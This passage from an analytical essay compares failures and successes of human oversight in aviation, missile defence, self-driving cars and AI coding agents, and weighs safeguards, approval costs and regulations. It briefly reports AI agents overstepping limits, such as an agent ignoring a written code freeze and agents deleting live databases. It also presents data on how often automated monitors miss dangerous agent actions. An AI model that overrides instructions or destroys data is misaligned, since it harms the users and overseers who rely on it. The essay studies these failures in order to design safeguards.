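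Nobody launched a missile, so people did stop this error. But it took them half an hour, even though they had better information than Petrov, and they took several steps towards war in the meantime. The article blames procedures that covered how to respond to an attack but gave officers no way to record that they didn't trust the display. Because this success looks quite like the failures, it is harder to say which features of the failures caused the harm.

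### Überlingen, where the machine was right

The collision of two aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 is the best argument against concluding from these two cases that a person should always have the last word. A Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

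Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground controllers. If two aircraft come too close, TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by telephone |
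| 103 | Last moment for the Zurich controller to order a normal descent and keep the required separation |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's co-pilot says "It says climb"; the pilot in command answers "He is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
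| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The controller was working alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual warning on his radar screen, and the back-up telephone was faulty. He was busy with a delayed airliner on another frequency. When he saw the Tupolev begin to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and went back to that airliner. He did not know that TCAS had given either crew an instruction.

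The Tupolev's pilot in command had reasons to trust the controller, who had spoken first and urgently, and had repeated the order. One paragraph of the aircraft's manual described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, although another prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction. The investigators also thought the pilot might not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. The co-pilot questioned the descent twice, but he had no official role on the flight and nobody pursued the question.

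The controller's order was late but not necessarily fatal by itself. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

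A general preference for human judgement would have led the Tupolev's crew to follow the controller, as they did. Petrov had relevant information that the computer lacked. The controller had less information than TCAS about what the two aircraft were doing, and he gave the Tupolev's crew the wrong direction for the Boeing. A better rule in both cases is to trust the source that has independent and current information about the danger.

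That is hard to work out in 36 seconds, so somebody has to decide beforehand which instruction takes priority. Three months after the collision, the investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, now agrees, according to Code7700, a website for pilots.

### The same accidents, different catch rates

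A few successes don't correct the bias in a list of failures, because what matters is how many successes there were. Call the share of dangerous errors that supervisors stop the catch rate. Then

accidents = dangerous errors × (1 − catch rate).

An outsider usually knows only the number on the left. Ten accidents could come from any of these hypothetical systems.

| Dangerous errors | Stopped | Accidents | Catch rate |
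|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99,990 | 10 | 99.99% |

Newspapers would report the same ten failures from the first system and the last, although the two need different remedies. The first machine makes few dangerous errors but its supervisors stop almost none of them, while the last makes many and its supervisors stop nearly all.

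Adding publicly known successes may not help. Suppose every accident becomes public, but only one success in 99 does. The third system would then have ten known accidents and ten known successes, so its catch rate would appear to be 50 per cent instead of 99. The second system would have the same public record if all its successes became known.

American missile warnings show how incomplete the record of successes can be. In 1979 and 1980, command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about objects their sensors had detected, and judged fewer than 100 a year potentially threatening. False data from faulty computers or communications equipment did not trigger a conference. NORAD estimated that such data appeared two or three times a year, but nobody recorded it before June 1980. A search of the files in 1979 would have found no such errors, even though officers had been dismissing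 them.

The record of the Patriot crews of 2003 also looks different when the false tracks they did not fire on are counted. If the "hundreds" of false missile tracks reported during the war means 200, and crews wrongly fired on two, they held fire 99 per cent of the time. This overstates their vigilance, since some tracks probably vanished or posed no apparent threat to anything the battery was defending. Still, most crews quite possibly caught most errors, even though the war made Patriot a standard example of failed oversight.

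### What a list of failures can and cannot establish

One well-documented accident can prove that something is possible, even if nobody knows the total number of cases in which it could have happened. The Replit deletion showed that an agent could ignore a written code freeze, and Überlingen showed that people could die when humans overrule a correct machine.

A good investigation can also show, step by step, how an accident happened, and so which changes would have interrupted it. The Uber calculations, for instance, hold regardless of how many other test drivers were watching the road that night. Knowing how a failure happens may justify a cheap remedy even if the failure is rare, particularly when the harm is irreversible.

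Failures alone cannot show how often oversight fails or whether it is getting worse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If nothing else had changed, the number of accidents should have roughly doubled too. The list of deleted databases could therefore grow even as agents become safer.

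Failures alone also cannot show how much each condition matters. Several supervisors in these cases were handling a second task, including Rogers in his gun battle and the controller in Zurich. Suppose that supervisors had a second task in eight out of ten accidents. The effect on risk depends on how often they have one on ordinary shifts, which the accident reports don't show. If they have one on 80 per cent of ordinary shifts, the second task makes no difference to the risk. If they have one on only 20 per cent, an accident is 16 times as likely on a shift with a second task.

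The remedy is to compare failures with successes in similar circumstances. Among the main cases, the closest such comparison is between the two Patriot batteries that mistook F/A-18s for missiles on the same night. They had the same equipment and received similar false information, but the battery that held its fire had more time to look. One pair cannot rule out other differences between the crews, but it is better evidence that time matters than another shootdown would be.

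### Data from 2026 on how often people and monitors intervene

Companies that run AI agents can record successes as well as failures. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Experienced users also let it act without approval more often, in over 40 per cent of sessions compared with about 20 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

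That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more to correct. And people who found the agent untrustworthy may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

Only some interruptions catch errors. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32 per cent applies to everyone, people interrupted to correct or inform the agent in roughly 2 to 3 per cent of turns. Calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how many errors they let through.

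Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents built on its models. Working from limited context, Claude judged that 73 per cent had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73 per cent figure measures only nominal oversight.

Planted errors, like the dangerous commands shown to Anthropic's paid testers, come closest to providing the denominator for a catch rate, because the researchers know exactly how many there were. But a catch rate applies only to the set of errors tested, and other tests of Anthropic's automated check produced very different figures.

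| Test of the automated check | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|
| Planted commands, 1,053 sessions | 89% |
| Real unauthorised actions by agents, 52 cases | 83% |
| Ambiguous requests in software operations, 128 scenarios | 19% |

The middle row comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version. The sample has only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 91 per cent. It also has the selection problem, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore contains no errors that everybody missed. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

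The last row comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which reports a stress test built around unclear permissions. Many of the risky changes were file edits. Anthropic automatically allows edits inside a project, so some of these edits never reach the check. Results should be closer to the first row for users whose agents work mostly on clear-cut tasks, and closer to the last row for users who give vague instructions on live systems.

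Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and the order could reverse across all sessions. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 1 in 30 automated ones, serious harm would have been found in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 8 of every 10,000 automated ones.

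The share of irreversible actions that are mistakes is still unknown. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, or about 8,000 in a million. If the check misses 11 per cent of mistakes, about one mistake gets through when one in 1,000 of those irreversible actions is a mistake, and about 88 get through when one in ten is.

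## Limits on autonomy drawn from these cases

Some irreversible mistakes will get past both an automated check and the person watching, so the remaining protection has to come from limits on how much damage a mistake can do.

1. Automated systems will sometimes err in ways that nobody foresees.
2. Nobody can undo some of these errors.
3. Organisations cannot rely on an assigned supervisor to catch them in time.

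The conclusion is that irreversible actions need safeguards that do not depend on that supervisor's attention.

### Objections to the argument

Most of the errors in these cases were arguably foreseeable, which is an argument for better engineering. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, and a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. But a known hazard does the same harm as an unknown one until someone fixes it, and some errors were hard to imagine, such as a system comparing two databases and emptying one of them.

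Testing cannot rule out serious errors either. If an agent completes n tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious error, a company that runs 100,000 tasks a year still cannot rule out about 30 serious errors in the next year, even if the new tasks resemble the old ones.

Irreversibility still matters in software, even though Replit and PocketOS both got their data back and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible. The data was recoverable because someone had kept copies that the agents could not reach, which is one of the safeguards recommended here. Copies also do not help once an agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger.

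The claim about supervisors rests on a collection of failures, but it doesn't require that supervisors usually fail. People do catch errors, as the crew of the Patriot battery that spared White's wingman did. A supervisor who stops nine errors in ten is well worth having, but if the tenth would kill someone, the organisation needs another safeguard too. Better displays and training may raise the catch rate, and a company that relies on this should first measure the improvement with planted errors.

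Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a safeguard can itself do irreversible harm. The argument needs a fourth premise, that the safeguard prevents more harm than it causes. This is easy to satisfy for a system that deletes data and much harder for one that shoots down missiles, where a few seconds of delay can lead to deaths.

Safeguards also fail, so it matters whether they fail in the same cases as the supervisor. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated check missed 116 of 1,053. The testers caught six of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise. A backup avoids this problem because it works whether or not anyone recognised the danger.

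### Six limits and what they cost

Narrow permissions limit an agent's account to what its task requires. A token that could only add and remove web domains would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible. But usually nobody knows at the start exactly what a task will require. If the permissions are too tight, the agent keeps stopping, and an annoyed user may give it access to everything. Tokens that expire after an hour are a decent compromise, since they can be fairly broad but won't work if another agent finds them in a file months later. Permissions also apply to one action at a time, so they would not have stopped the agent in Hossain's scenario from sending raw invoice data to the auditor.

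Delayed deletion takes data out of use immediately but destroys it later. PocketOS's customers discovered the loss the next morning, well within the 48 hours that Railway now allows. Keeping 100 gigabytes for two more days costs $1 at a hypothetical price of 15 cents per gigabyte per month. But a short delay protects only data that somebody will miss quickly. An archive that the company opens once a year would be gone before anyone noticed. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay, or the limit is no longer enforced.

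A separately held backup is a copy that the agent cannot alter with its credentials. If PocketOS had kept a nightly backup in another company's storage, it would have lost at most a day's bookings from its own records instead of three months'. A company needs to pay for the storage and practice restoring the copy regularly, because it doesn't know whether a backup works until it has restored one. Backups are less useful against slow corruption. If an agent introduces errors that nobody notices for six weeks, the company needs a copy from before the errors began.

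Consent from a second person helps only if that person has information the first one lacks. Suppose two reviewers each miss half of all errors. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 25 per cent. If they read the same wrong file, they may both miss 50 per cent, and the second review only adds delay. Aboard the Vincennes, Rogers got his second opinion from Admiral Less, who was relying on the ship's own misidentification. A rule requiring an assessment from another ship's radar would have obliged Carlson to speak up.

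The same limit might have saved White if nobody could ready the launchers until an operator had read out the target's speed. It would have been harder to apply in the Tornado case, because the crew that fired on it had at most a minute and poor communications.

A restricted operating area keeps a system in conditions where its designers have reason to trust it. The area might be a copy of the files for an AI agent or slow streets for a test car, although the September case suggests that links can lead out of a copy. The restriction also limits what designers can learn, since testing a car only up to 25 mph gives no evidence about how it drives at 45. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for Patriot, but an enemy might also use them. A corridor also gives little protection if the crew's equipment displays it poorly, as happened with Flight 655.

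The last limit is a safe default for when nobody responds. An agent waiting for approval to delete a volume should keep waiting. A moving car needs a different default, because doing nothing leaves it moving. Uber's software could have braked gently while it was unsure. If it had started braking at 3 m/s² when it gave Herzberg her third label, 4.2 seconds before impact, the car would have stopped in about 73 of the roughly 80 metres it had, even with the jerk limit. Traffic engineers commonly assume that drivers brake about this hard when a light turns yellow, so a driver following the car would have had a reasonable chance to react. But the car would also have slowed for many harmless objects.

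A battery under missile attack has no safe default, because both firing and holding fire can kill people. The Army could instead have made automatic mode expire after a few hours unless a commander renewed it. Batteries would then have spent much less of the month in that mode, but it might have lapsed just before a salvo arrived.

### When to ask for approval

A company cannot ask a person about every action, so it needs a rule for choosing. Without a request, the expected loss from an action is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. With a request, the company pays the cost of asking but avoids the errors that the reviewer catches. Asking is therefore worthwhile if

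catch rate × error probability × loss > cost of asking.

Suppose reviewing a request takes 30 seconds of a developer's time at $72 an hour, which costs 60 cents. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss has an expected loss of $10. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, and at that rate a review would prevent $1.70 of expected loss. After 50 requests they caught about 5 per cent, so a review would prevent only 50 cents, less than the review costs.

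Applied mechanically, the rule would require approval for this action in the morning but not in the afternoon. That would be silly, since the action is just as dangerous in the afternoon. The company should make fewer requests, so that the reviewer still reads the important ones.

The next example shows how much this matters. Each day, a hypothetical agent proposes three kinds of action:

- 2 deletions of live data, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 loss
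- 18 changes to live settings, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a $1,000 loss
- 180 edits to test files, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a $5 loss

Without any review, the expected loss is $245 a day. The table assumes that the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80 to 10 per cent as the number of requests rises. This is roughly the range between Hossain's best-informed volunteers, who had 12 requests each, and Anthropic's testers.

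| Company asks about | Requests per day | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions only | 2 | 80% | $160.00 | $1.20 | $158.80 |
| Deletions and settings | 20 | 60% | $141.60 | $12.00 | $129.60 |
| Everything | 200 | 10% | $24.50 | $120.00 | −$95.50 |

Asking the reviewer about changes to the settings adds 18 requests and lowers the total benefit by about $29 a day, because the reviewer becomes worse at catching bad deletions. This happens even though each of these requests, considered alone, prevents $1.20 of expected loss at a 60 per cent catch rate and costs 60 cents. Asking about settings would increase the total benefit only if the reviewer could still catch more than about 72 per cent of errors across all 20 requests. An assessment of whether to ask must therefore include the attention that each request takes from the others.

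The average cost of a request should also include mistaken refusals. Hossain's best-informed volunteers refused 14 per cent of harmless requests. If each of these refusals led to $5 of extra work, the average would rise by 70 cents, to $1.30.

The company usually has to guess the probability of an error, but a rough guess is often enough. In this example, asking for approval of deletions would still be worthwhile if they were 100 times less likely to go wrong. The size of the loss matters just as much, and other limits can reduce it. If delayed deletion cut the loss from $100,000 to $500, a request would prevent only 40 cents of expected loss and would no longer be worth making. So it makes sense to make deletions recoverable first, then decide which still need approval.

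### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does not require a human in the loop, and that phrase does not appear in it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase was also missing from the 2012 version.

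Some of its other requirements are more concrete. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Operators must also receive clear feedback on the system's status, which might have shown the tactical director in 2003 that his batteries were in automatic mode.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, a description that fits Patriot and Aegis. To count as supervised, a system must be designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This requirement is close to effective oversight, and a Patriot battery whose crew had only seconds to abort might not meet it.

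Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the rule that lets officials waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review. The exemptions may have been too wide, or the prospect of what CSIS calls an "incredibly rigorous" process may have deterred developers.

These terms come from the January 2023 text and may have changed. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September 2026 and a review every year. US Senator Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to the defense secretary that a rapid rewrite could compress testing or curtail operators' judgement. His office says he also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. A Senate committee approved its own rules in June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate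 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system on which a mission depends. This understandably prevents a contractor from switching off an air defence system during an attack, but it also rules out one kind of safeguard that the military does not control. Arms Control Today reports that earlier in the year the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

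The directive covers weapon systems, so software that proposes targets, such as Maven, fits it awkwardly. CSIS argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The directive does not cover coding agents. The Pentagon's separate guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

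No treaty fills these gaps. In November 2026, a United Nations review conference on conventional weapons failed to agree to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted this outcome (ICRC, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that states do not share a definition of such weapons.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system in a safe state. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations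 using high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not specify how much time the supervisor must have.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and education, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary of the amendments as first proposed, lists Article 14 among the duties affected.

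Article 14 would not have directly covered any of the four main cases, even if they had happened in Europe after these dates. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle laws. Its list of high-risk uses does not include software development, so a company in PocketOS's position would have had no duty under Article 14 to supervise its coding agent.

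Guidance written for AI agents comes closer to the lessons of the deleted databases. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework that advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data from the start, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve significant actions, such as irreversible ones. Companies still have to work out how many approval requests their staff can review properly.

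### Ben Green's criticism of oversight mandates

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if the oversight doesn't work. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies and finds two problems. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the supervising the policies expect of them. Second, the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because officials can cite the human supervisor as a reason to adopt a system they might otherwise have rejected.

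Arizona's rules in 2018 illustrate his concern. The operator's presence exempted Uber from the state's safety declaration, and nobody asked for evidence about the operator either.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. After the Tempe crash, NTSB (2019) similarly recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. A group of experts would evaluate each plan before the state granted a permit.

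There is a reasonable case for requiring human supervision by law. Without a mandate, a company can save money by removing the supervisor, much as Uber removed its second operator. A legal duty gives courts and regulators something to enforce, and it gives employees who want more time or better information a basis for demanding them. Human supervisors are useful for more than catching errors. Someone refused a benefit by an algorithm may need a person who can hear an appeal and has the authority to change the decision.

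This defence works best for mandates that specify what the supervisor must be able to do. Article 14 does this to some extent, but staying "aware" of automation bias is a weak requirement. Mosier and Skitka's pilots made about as many errors when the researchers held them accountable as when they didn't, and a warning about bias would probably do little better. A stronger mandate would require companies to plant errors and report how many their supervisors caught. This would largely answer Green's objection, since a company with a useless supervisor would have to publish a figure showing it. The objection would still have some force in areas such as air defence, where realistic tests are expensive and crews may guess that they are in one.

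### The case for wider autonomy

Limits on autonomy also prevent machines from doing good. The White House memorandum criticizes the "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI, and argues that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Directive 3000.09 likewise states that reducing the risk of failure does not mean never engaging a target. The argument for speed is strongest in missile defence. The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. It expected future wars to be more demanding than the invasion of Iraq, with Patriot facing missiles and aircraft at once, but it still recommended more operator control over major actions.

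Waiting for consent can be just as harmful outside war. Suppose an agent notices on a Friday evening that a thief is copying a company's customer records. It could block the connection in a second, but the person who can approve this is away until Monday. By then the thief will have the records, and no backup can make them private again. The company should let the agent block connections without approval, because someone can easily restore a connection it blocked by mistake. The company need not let the agent delete the compromised server. Limits based on whether people can reverse an action still allow a good deal of autonomy in an emergency.

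Too many restrictions can also leave a system with fewer safeguards than a moderate number would, because users turn them off. Many of the users whose agents damaged their files had switched on automatic approval to avoid frequent prompts. Staff have less reason to turn off all approval checks if their company lets agents take harmless actions without approval.

Better models strengthen the case for fewer approval requests. In the earlier example, each change to live settings had a 1 in 500 chance of causing a $1,000 loss. If a new model cut that to 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would be 20 cents, and a 60-cent review would not be worthwhile even if it caught every error. But the company would need evidence for the lower rate, which by the 3/n rule takes about 15,000 error-free trials under similar conditions. The company must also allow for any growth in the number of tasks.

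Better models weaken the case for backups much less, because a backup takes up nobody's attention. If a separate copy costs $30 a month and would prevent a $100,000 loss, it is worth the money as long as the agent would cause such a loss at least once every 3,333 months (about 280 years) on average.
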